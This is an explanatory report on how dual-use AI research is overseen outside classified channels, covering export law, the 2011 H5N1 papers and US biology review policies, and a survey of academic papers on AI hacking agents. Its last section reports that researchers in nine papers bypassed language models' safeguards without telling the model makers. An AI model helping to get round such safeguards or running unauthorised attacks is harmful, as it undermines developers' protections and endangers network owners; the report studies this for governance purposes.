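# Security oversight of dual-use AI research outside classified channels

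## What dual-use AI research is and who may restrict it

Dual-use research is research with legitimate aims whose results or tools could also help someone cause serious harm. Identifying the mutations that let an animal virus spread between people helps with pandemic surveillance, but might also help someone start a pandemic. A program that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the firm that has to repair them. In AI, the usual worry is that a model will do this kind of work itself, on request. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet et al., 2026) puts dual-use risk first among six governance problems because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) can lower the barriers to harmful capabilities once they have access to chemistry, biology or hacking tools.

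Much dual-use AI research happens in companies and universities whose staff hold no security clearance, and a good part of it becomes public. No single law or body oversees it. Oversight comes instead from employers' own reviews, journals, funders, export law and voluntary arrangements with governments. People also disagree about which research counts as dual-use. Even in biology, where the debate is oldest, many researchers may not recognise that their work has dual-use potential, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). The document also states that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such work against its benefits, and that journals which screen manuscripts do so voluntarily and unevenly.

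Three other terms need defining. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Such information includes the genome of a lethal virus, the details of an unpatched software flaw, and a reliable method for removing a chatbot's refusals. Disinformation is a separate problem, since it is false. Classified channels are the offices, networks and meetings where government secrecy rules apply, open only to people with a clearance and a need to know. The work done there includes some biodefence and intelligence agencies' use of undisclosed software flaws. Tests of whether a chatbot can help design a nuclear weapon also happen there, because only people who already know the design can mark the answers. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with authorised access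 to sensitive systems or knowledge, such as a microbiologist with a key to the freezer, an administrator with the network passwords, or an engineer who can copy a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

### Findings, models and datasets

A research project can release a finding, a tool or model, or a dataset, and these carry different risks. The finding is the idea itself, for example that a certain training method makes a model much better at breaking into networks. A person can run the tool or model without understanding the idea, and others can use the dataset to build a tool of their own. In Bostrom's typology, as summarized in the forum post *Types of information hazards*, an idea can create a risk without any detailed specification, while a "data hazard" lies in specifics such as a pathogen's genetic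 sequence or a blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. Drawing attention to something already known can also be a hazard.

Who gains most from a release depends on whether it contains insights, code, model weights or data. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reasoned that a strong insight matters most to capable people who could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to less capable people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to those who lack the money to train a model. By extension, a biological dataset would be worth most to someone who can train a model but has no laboratory to make the measurements.

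Developers can therefore release some parts of their work and withhold others. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but withheld the weights of its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. A team at the University of Washington designed another model, Grover, to generate fake news so that others could study the threat. The team published the code immediately, sent the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who requested them, and released those weights to everyone some months later.

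### What US law lets the government restrict

American policy starts with National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was using American science to build weapons. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson had found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed only a minor share. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, excluding proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent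 possible". Where national security requires control, the directive makes classification the means. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant, and must review the question periodically afterwards.

On its face, this lets an agency either make the work secret or leave it alone, with no category for results that are unclassified but too sensitive to publish. But the last sentence of the directive contains an exception, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a comment written when the directive was new, warned that a careful reading of the text and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for renewed control. The loophole is probably this exception, since it allows restrictions under export law.

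The larger difficulty for AI is that the directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. A company that trains a model with its own money therefore has neither the protection a grant would bring nor the threat of classification. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a private laboratory's discovery starts out unclassified.

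Even so, Reagan's principles "largely govern" federal research policy today, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 2024 that the principles remained valid but listed four changes since 1985: commercial innovation now matters more to military performance, academic work is closer to the market, the internet has made research global, and China has replaced the Soviet Union as the rival. The first change makes the directive an awkward fit for AI, because the directive dates from a time when universities and government laboratories did the sensitive work.

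The US government has increased its scrutiny of people and funding while leaving the information itself mostly unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service describes the current framework as dealing with researchers' foreign relationships and conduct. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) extends this approach with automated vetting of grant proposals, continuous monitoring of some funded projects, and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies. It also calls for rolling back over-classification that keeps useful people out of national security work. Most of these measures are tied to federal grants, so they too do not apply to companies that fund their own research.

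### Export law and the reward for publishing

Export controls apply to private companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as goods. They treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Two exemptions exclude most open research from the regulations.

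One exclusion covers published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's reviewers with the intention that it become public if the journal accepts it. The two exceptions are some published encryption software, unless its source code meets separate conditions, and files ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun or its frame. In the second exception, the government decided that a file on the internet was close enough to the object to need controlling. A regulator could write a similar exception for model weights, but the section had none as of August 2026.

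The other exemption is for fundamental research, and it is broader than Reagan's directive because it does not depend on federal money. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts such results if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The exemption still applies if a sponsor briefly delays publication to check for patentable material, but researchers who accept a restriction on publication lose it until the restriction expires. Research voluntarily submitted to the government for prepublication review still qualifies if it is released in line with the outcome of the review.

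The export rules unintentionally penalise caution, at the margin. Once a researcher, institution or company holds technology back as restricted or proprietary, it becomes subject to the rules if it is of a kind they cover. Suppose a team finds an alarming capability in a model and keeps the method to itself out of caution. It may not need a licence, which depends on the technology and the destination, but it now has to check before explaining the method to a foreign colleague, even one in the same building. It would not have to check if it had published everything.

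The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation exempts information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not aimed chiefly at a practical goal. This research exemption depends on the purpose of the work, whereas the American one depends on whether the researchers are free to publish. An applied AI project that involves listed technology could therefore be exempt in the United States but need a licence in Germany until the researchers publish it. Britain kept the same exemptions when it left the EU. Its Export Control Act of 2002 also bars ministers from regulating communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the release of information to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than needed.

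### Courts, bombs and patents

American courts almost never issue a prior restraint, an order that blocks a publication in advance. In 1971 the Nixon administration sought one to keep the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying it. A researcher publishing her own unclassified result has an even stronger case than the *Times* did.

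It is unsettled whether the same protection covers model weights. Several groups told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, that it does. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, records their argument that some courts have treated source code as protected expression and that weights likewise communicate information to a computer. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, however, has argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

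Nuclear weapons are the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on their design is restricted from the moment it exists, regardless of who produced or funded it, and is therefore called "born secret". In 1979 a Wisconsin magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much the same information, and the government dropped its case. The article came out that November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. The case shows that a judge will block publication when the subject is a hydrogen bomb, but that such an order achieves little once a second person can work out the same information.

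Patents are the other exception. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency judges that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts a year, is renewable, and can cover private inventors who received no government funding. It applies only to patent applicants, so a company that keeps its method as a trade secret is not subject to one.

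The author or the author's employer usually decides whether to publish unclassified, privately funded AI research. An official who wants restraint can ask for it, as happened in the dispute over academic cryptography between 1977 and 1982, or can test the limits of export law, as an order of June 2026 did.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

If authors are to decide, they need a way to tell a dangerous paper from a useful one. Shevlane and Dafoe's method is still a good place to start. They compare how much publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to guard against misuse. For each group, they ask what it could do without the paper and what it can do with it. The results are very different for a software bug and a dangerous pathogen.

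The first question is whether attackers would have found the result anyway, because if so, publishing it does little harm. Software bugs are in constant supply, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so there is a fair chance that some criminal already has a given bug and may have shared it. By contrast, only a few laboratories may be able to find a new way to make a virus more transmissible. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that publishing is harmless because another team will publish the same result next month. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is the most contestable step in their paper, because a laboratory that holds back alone while its rivals publish does not improve security. But if every laboratory could justify publishing by pointing to the others, none would ever hold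 anything back, and it is hard to see what else could prevent that.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others leave the reader to find money, equipment and skills. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. By this measure, publishing a software bug can be more dangerous than publishing virology research, because a teenager can use a bug with working exploit code, while the reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory and trained people. Defensive research can also help attackers, who can learn what to evade from the design of a detection system.

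Programmers can often patch a software bug within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, HIV being the standard example. Telling defenders about a threat achieves little if no defence is possible, but the same reasoning can favour publication where scientists could develop a treatment in reasonable time. The case for publication also depends on whether the paper brings more people to work on the problem and whether they already knew about the danger.

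A fix must then reach everyone who needs it. Software on a phone or laptop often updates itself overnight, and a website's owner can repair it for all visitors at once, but a vaccine has to be given to people one at a time. Locks also have to be fixed individually. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because he had brought the habits of computer security to a field where someone has to fix each door by hand. The uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, since its blueprint doesn't help anyone build a defense such as a bunker.

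AI researchers borrowed their publication habits from computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe think was a mistake. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary human behaviour, which can't be patched like software. In 2019, for example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice. Automatic detection is of limited help because an attacker can train a model against the detector. The Grover team found that when they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Publication also helps defenders less than in computer security, because the most likely defenders, such as Facebook, employ enough AI researchers to have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research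 will do net harm to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

The framework holds up better than that verdict, because they measured nothing and had in mind an AI that wrote fake news. The defence against a model that finds software flaws is a patch, so the established practices of computer security may still suit it, provided the patch arrives before the attack. A model that designs proteins is better compared to a pathogen, because the defences against it are biological.

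### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately considered only security, setting aside economic growth, scientific progress, and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing. A result can therefore fail their test and still deserve publication. Openness also has security benefits. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2004 that public source code helps defenders more than hackers, because its flaws are hard to hide anyway and outsiders who see them can help repair them. Armies, by contrast, keep their minefields secret because they have little to learn from strangers. Much of the argument about AI is over whether a model is more like source code or a minefield.

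The NTIA's 2024 report on models whose weights anyone can download is the fullest official statement of the case for openness. The agency considered whether to restrict, monitor or promote such releases. Restriction might keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states. But the NTIA argued that it would also shut independent researchers out of work on safety and bias, push talent and investment to more permissive countries, and achieve little if other countries kept releasing weights. Size limits would also miss known harms, because people were making sexual images of children with models far smaller than the 10-billion-parameter minimum in the official definition of a dual-use foundation model. The agency recommended monitoring and advised against restricting open weights for now.

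That was a reasonable reading of thin evidence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told the agency that no study had yet evaluated how much a model trained on material such as the virology literature would add to a weapons effort. The advice looks less sound now. By June 2026 Jimenez and colleagues, who favour building AI scientists, were asking for limits on access to dangerous capabilities and for evaluations before deployment. Federal policy has meanwhile moved further towards openness in one respect, since the AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly encourages open weights. The White House strategy of August 2026 accepts that advanced AI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", and proposes to meet them by staying ahead, on the ground that resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress".

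Monitoring also had a weakness in 2024 that neither document removes. If monitors discover a danger after the weights are public, they can warn people and help them prepare, but they cannot get the copies back.

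## The 2011 bird flu papers and the review of biology research

In the autumn of 2011 two groups of virologists reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use because the infection resembles human flu in some respects. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The virus seldom infects people and had rarely passed from one person to another, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died.

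Both groups used well-known techniques. As few as five mutations could be enough to make Fouchier's virus transmissible between mammals, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Kawaoka used less virulent strains and studied changes to haemagglutinin, a key viral protein. Neither group designed its experiments to measure how deadly or contagious the new viruses were, which later made it hard to agree on what the papers would enable others to do.

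The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, so American officials could have raised concerns before it began. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that NIH had engaged the Rotterdam department to support US pandemic planning, on terms that bound foreign institutions to NIH policies. But the government had no general policy on dual-use biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the government, had proposed a framework in June 2007. The board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

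### The advice to redact

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions of both papers but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that a person, group or government could use the details to build a virus deadlier than the 1918 flu. They accepted that the world needed to know such a virus was possible, and thought that publishing the conclusions without the methods would give most of the benefit with the least risk.

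The board could only advise, so the government passed its recommendations to the authors and editors as non-binding requests, and the journals voluntarily held the papers back. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. The pause lasted about a year.

Redaction would have worked only if the missing details could still reach the people who needed them, such as laboratories watching for the same mutations in wild and farmed birds. The US government said in December 2011 that it was working on a secure way to share them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva to consider whether this was practical. The group included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight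 security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

They gave several reasons. No system existed for deciding who could see the details or for sending them securely, and no organisation had the authority to run one. The legitimate readers were scattered across many countries with different laws, and the details were unlikely to stay confidential once they all had copies. A knowledgeable virologist could also work out much of what was missing, because the methods were standard. The group said such a system might be needed in future, but could not see how to build one in time.

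The argument that specialists could infer the missing methods is weaker than the others. The board may not have been worried about such specialists, and redaction might still have stopped someone less skilled. But the practical objections were serious enough on their own, because the government was proposing to withhold the methods before it had any way to share them with people who had good reason to see them.

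### The board's reversal

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers after the Geneva meeting, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members questioned the authors, heard new unpublished data and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

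NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The mutation data might improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding public health information and cooperate less on flu as a result. Their support was conditional on the published paper not including any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties.

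The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's revised paper already contained such information. In their view, his modified viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as lethal as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might evolve differently than in the laboratory, so looking for Fouchier's mutations could distract from more important ones. They thought existing surveillance was too slow anyway to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

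In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought the board had come to understand the public health value of the work better. This may explain the vote on his own paper, but the split over Fouchier's paper was partly about a factual question, what Fouchier's viruses could do. Eighteen experts could not agree on this even though they had the manuscript and could question the author, and a university committee would usually have less information.

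All the board's members agreed that the review had come too late. They wrote that institutions should identify dual-use problems early in the research, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. By March 2012 the viruses already existed and dozens of people knew how to make them, so the only decision left was how many more people would learn.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also took the position that Fouchier's paper needed an export licence before he could send it to an American journal. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American dispute took Dutch officials by surprise, and they saw an export licence as their only instrument. European export rules exempted fundamental research but not applied research.

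Scientists called this censorship. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, though he risked up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June.

Erasmus went to court to challenge the licence requirement. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence, which implied that later studies of the same kind would need one too. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had already received its licence. Export law was the only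 binding control in the affair, and the judges did not decide whether a government may use it to require a licence for a scientific paper.

### The US review system, 2012 to 2024

The US government issued its first oversight policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. It covered "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that one could reasonably expect to produce knowledge or technology that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. To limit the work involved, agencies only had to review projects that met two conditions. The project had to use one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola, anthrax, plague and smallpox. It also had to be likely to have one of seven effects:

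- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list.

The 2012 policy made funding agencies responsible for finding such projects. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other research institutions their own duties, using the same two lists. Together they set up the following process:

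1. The lead researcher checks whether the project uses a listed agent and might have a listed effect.
2. A committee at the institution, called an institutional review entity, decides whether the project is research of concern and weighs its risks and benefits.
3. The institution drafts a risk mitigation plan with the researcher. The plan might change the experiment, tighten laboratory security, test whether existing drugs work against the new agent, or settle how and when to publish.
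4. The funding agency approves the plan and can make it a condition of the grant. If no plan reduces the risk enough, the agency can ask for voluntary redaction, consider classifying the work, or refuse or withdraw the money.

Redaction remained an option under the 2012 policy, although participants at the Geneva meeting had found it unworkable a month earlier. According to a footnote in the policy, restricting publication may also have consequences under export law, because withheld results can lose the exemption for fundamental research.

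The lists made the rules easy to apply but left gaps, such as the omission of coronaviruses. Guidance in 2017 created a separate review for work that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In May 2024 the government combined the two systems in a single policy, which required review of laboratory work in two categories: dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational research that might produce models directly enabling the design of a pandemic pathogen or a new toxin, regardless of who funded the research.

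### The order of May 2025 and the policy that followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order required agencies to stop funding certain dangerous gain-of-function research abroad and to suspend other such research they funded until a new policy was ready.

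The science office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

The policy keeps the seven effects almost word for word but drops the list of pathogens, so it can now apply to any biological agent. Agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the effects. If a project only has the potential to produce such an effect, an agency may fund it after extra review. An effect counts as potential only if experts in the field judge its likelihood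 to be more than trivial. A separate ban covers research involving foreign countries, institutions or people on a government list.

The steps are similar to those of 2014, but stricter. The researcher must now state in writing whether the project falls under the definitions. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise assess it and write a mitigation plan. A single national review body, independent of the project, then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If dangerous results turn up unexpectedly, the researcher must stop work immediately and report them within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, false statements may also expose them to claims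 under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

The mitigation plan also has a new purpose. Under the older policies, it could allow a dangerous experiment to go ahead with precautions. Now it has to change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such work, reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. This seems right, since both men set out to make a flu virus more transmissible. Under the new policy, NIH would have had to turn them down before they started, and there would have been no papers to redact. The world would also have lost the warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which even the board's dissenters thought valuable.

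Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to give institutions detailed guidance. A newsletter published that day by the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy but mentioned no agency guidance. The suspension ordered in May 2025 remains in force until agencies issue the guidance and set up the new reviews.

### How well the committees work

There is little published evidence on whether institutional committees identify the research they should. The first step depends on researchers recognising a risk in their own work, and the WHO says many may not. An institution could also lose a grant if its committee objects. The 2012 policy required agencies to tell the White House how many projects they had identified, but those counts cannot show how many they missed.

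The authors, the journals' reviewers and the government all recognised the dual-use risk of the bird flu research before publication, but only after the viruses had been made. Two years after publication, Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the biosecurity board, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. NIH also seems to think the existing arrangements need improving, since its *Request for Comment* (2026) includes a draft policy that would strengthen institutional biosafety committees, which oversee laboratory safety, and extend their remit to all biohazards.

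The 2026 policy may finally produce data on how often researchers' self-assessment fails. The national review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. If it picks them at random and publishes the results, outsiders could estimate the failure rate. However, the policy does not require these audits, and the body's annual public report only has to cover its recommendations.

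### Would the same system work for AI?

Several authors want to bring this kind of review to AI. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that the National Science Foundation could require universities to set up dual-use committees as a condition of its grants. Each committee would include at least two academics, an ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of communities the research might affect. It would review grant-funded work on autonomous systems before publication, licensing or a commercial partnership, and keep public records of its decisions. Such grant conditions have worked before, since funders already require ethics review of research on human subjects. But the review would come at the end of the project, when the biosecurity board found it least useful. The public records would also need careful editing, because explaining why a result is dangerous can itself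 be an information hazard.

A bigger problem is that similar oversight of AI would not cover most of the important work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that many earlier oversight systems bound only government grantees and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. Under the new biology policy, institutions that take federal life sciences money must look for dangerous projects that others have paid for and report them each year, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do so. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. An AI company that trains models with its investors' money is in the same position as a private laboratory without grants.

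Laboratories without federal funding that ignore the advice may become ineligible for government contracts as well as grants. A similar rule could cover AI companies that want to sell to the government. It would not affect companies that do not, and officials who depended on a company's model might be reluctant to enforce it.

The list of pathogens has no obvious equivalent in AI, because a general-purpose model is not built around one hazardous ingredient. The list of effects is easier to adapt. For example, a reviewer could ask whether a project is likely to produce a model that can break into well-defended networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen. The 2026 policy moved from listed pathogens to outcomes, which has made the biology system a better template for AI than it was in 2012.

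Timing is the hardest part of applying this kind of review to AI. Fouchier knew before he started that he wanted a virus that could spread through the air, so a reviewer could have judged the plan. AI developers often train a model for general use and test it afterwards to find out what it can do. If a committee applied the biology threshold, a more than trivial likelihood of a dangerous result, to each new model, it would flag almost every leading model, because models much larger than their predecessors would often meet that threshold. A higher threshold would miss capabilities that nobody had predicted.

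The duty to stop and report unexpected results applies better to AI. A developer would have to pause when tests revealed a dangerous capability, secure the model and notify an outside body within a day. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a broader approach for AI-enabled biology, assessing a model's capabilities and safeguards before research begins and conducting further reviews throughout. Repeated review makes sense for a technology whose risks appear late, but it gives committees much more to do. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, supports institutional dual-use review of systems that automate research, but warns that human approval could become a formality.

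For now, federal policy leaves most of this gap open. The ban on dangerous research does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to have a group of officials monitor AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it. That choice is defensible if a design can become dangerous only in a laboratory. But the rule covers only laboratories that take federal money, and someone who downloads a design tool may work in one that does not.

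## Published papers on AI agents that hack

Since 2023, academics have published dozens of papers on AI agents that break into computer systems with little or no human help. The stated purpose is usually penetration testing, in which an organisation has people attack its own network to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Skilled testers are scarce, so an agent that could do their work would help organisations that cannot hire them. The same agent would work against a network whose owner never agreed to a test. Unlike biologists who study pathogens with federal money, the researchers who build these agents do not have to assess the project for misuse before they start.

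In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined what such researchers write about the risk. Both work at TU Wien in Vienna and build hacking agents themselves. The current version of their survey covers 54 papers that appeared between 2023 and June 2026.

### How the papers deal with misuse

Happe and Cito first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Because many papers in this field exist only as preprints, which are posted online without peer review, Happe and Cito also checked 186 papers that cite two early ones, and added 19. A paper qualified if its main contribution was an agent in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and if its authors had tested the agent. The survey excluded benchmarks, capability tests and industry threat reports, so it covers little of what AI companies publish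 about their own models.

Happe scored each paper on eleven points and discussed the difficult papers with Cito. Most of the points came from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Two AI models then scored the papers using the same instructions, and Happe and Cito settled the disagreements.

Thirty-one papers (57%) mention that someone could misuse the agent. Only eight (15%) report a concrete countermeasure, including seven of the 31 that mention misuse. Happe and Cito count three things as concrete: telling the responsible company about a flaw or a way around a model's safeguards, withholding or restricting the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Most papers (91%) describe precautions for the experiment itself, such as an isolated network or a person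 who approves the agent's actions, but these do not restrict anyone who later downloads the code.

Twenty-one papers have public source code, and another six include the prompts that direct the agent but not the full code. The remaining 27 have neither, but only four of them cite security as the reason for withholding the code or limiting who could have it. The other 23 include no information on whether the code is available. Awareness of the risk does not seem to make researchers hold back, since 70% of the papers with public code or prompts mention dual use, against 44% of the rest. If Shevlane and Dafoe are right that code matters most to less capable people, the 21 papers with public code deserve the most attention.

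In nine papers, researchers bypassed the safeguards of the language model they used, and none of these papers reports telling the company that made the model. Happe and Cito trace the habit to the two early papers they started from, one of which was their own. Security researchers who find ordinary software flaws practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. This was done in the one paper in the survey where researchers found a new software flaw. Researchers apparently do not yet think of a model's safeguards as something a company can repair.

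The 15% figure is probably too low. It counts only what papers report, and some authors may have contacted a company without saying so. It also excludes general advice on securing a network, which would raise the share to about a third. Most of the agents automate well-known attacks, for which general advice is often the right response. On the most generous assumptions, which count all unreleased code as a deliberate precaution, 70% of the papers have some countermeasure and 30% still have none.

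The survey also does not show whether any published agent has helped a criminal, or how much of an agent's ability comes from the published code rather than from the commercial model it runs on. The distinction matters for any kind of review, because an agent that is harmless when published may become dangerous when someone connects it to a newer model. Only two of the 54 papers warn about this.

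### Who can refuse a paper

University ethics boards act earliest and can require changes to a study or refuse to let it begin, but they exist to protect research participants. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs them, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A study in which an agent attacks an isolated test network has no human subjects, so researchers usually have no reason to apply for review. Happe and Cito thought a review might have been appropriate for nine of the 54 papers, for example because the agent reached its target over the public internet, but there is no mention of one in any of the nine.

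A case from 2021 shows how narrow the boards' task is. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux operating system, without their consent, to see whether the maintainers would notice the flaws. The university's board decided that this was not research on human subjects, and a leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted the paper. The maintainers objected publicly. That conference and another, USENIX Security, set up research ethics committees the following year, partly because of the controversy, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues. Their study draws on 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviews with 20 researchers, including some who had chaired the committees.

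A conference committee starts work only after authors submit a finished paper, when any hacking agent it describes already works. If a reviewer flags the paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors. The committee then advises the conference chairs, who decide. The chairs can reject the paper or publish it with a statement about the ethical problem. These committees know the subject better than most university boards, which Hantke and colleagues note often lack technical expertise and do not exist in many countries.

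USENIX Security has imposed the strictest ethics requirements on its authors but has recently relaxed its rules. For its 2025 conference, it required every paper to include a section on ethics. It rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mainly because they lacked this section. USENIX asked authors to consider both tangible harms, such as financial loss, and violations of people's rights. For 2026, it required an appendix of up to a page on who might benefit from the work or be harmed by it, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was inadequate. Of the six conferences that Happe and Cito compared, only USENIX Security required every author to list either mitigations or the remaining risks.

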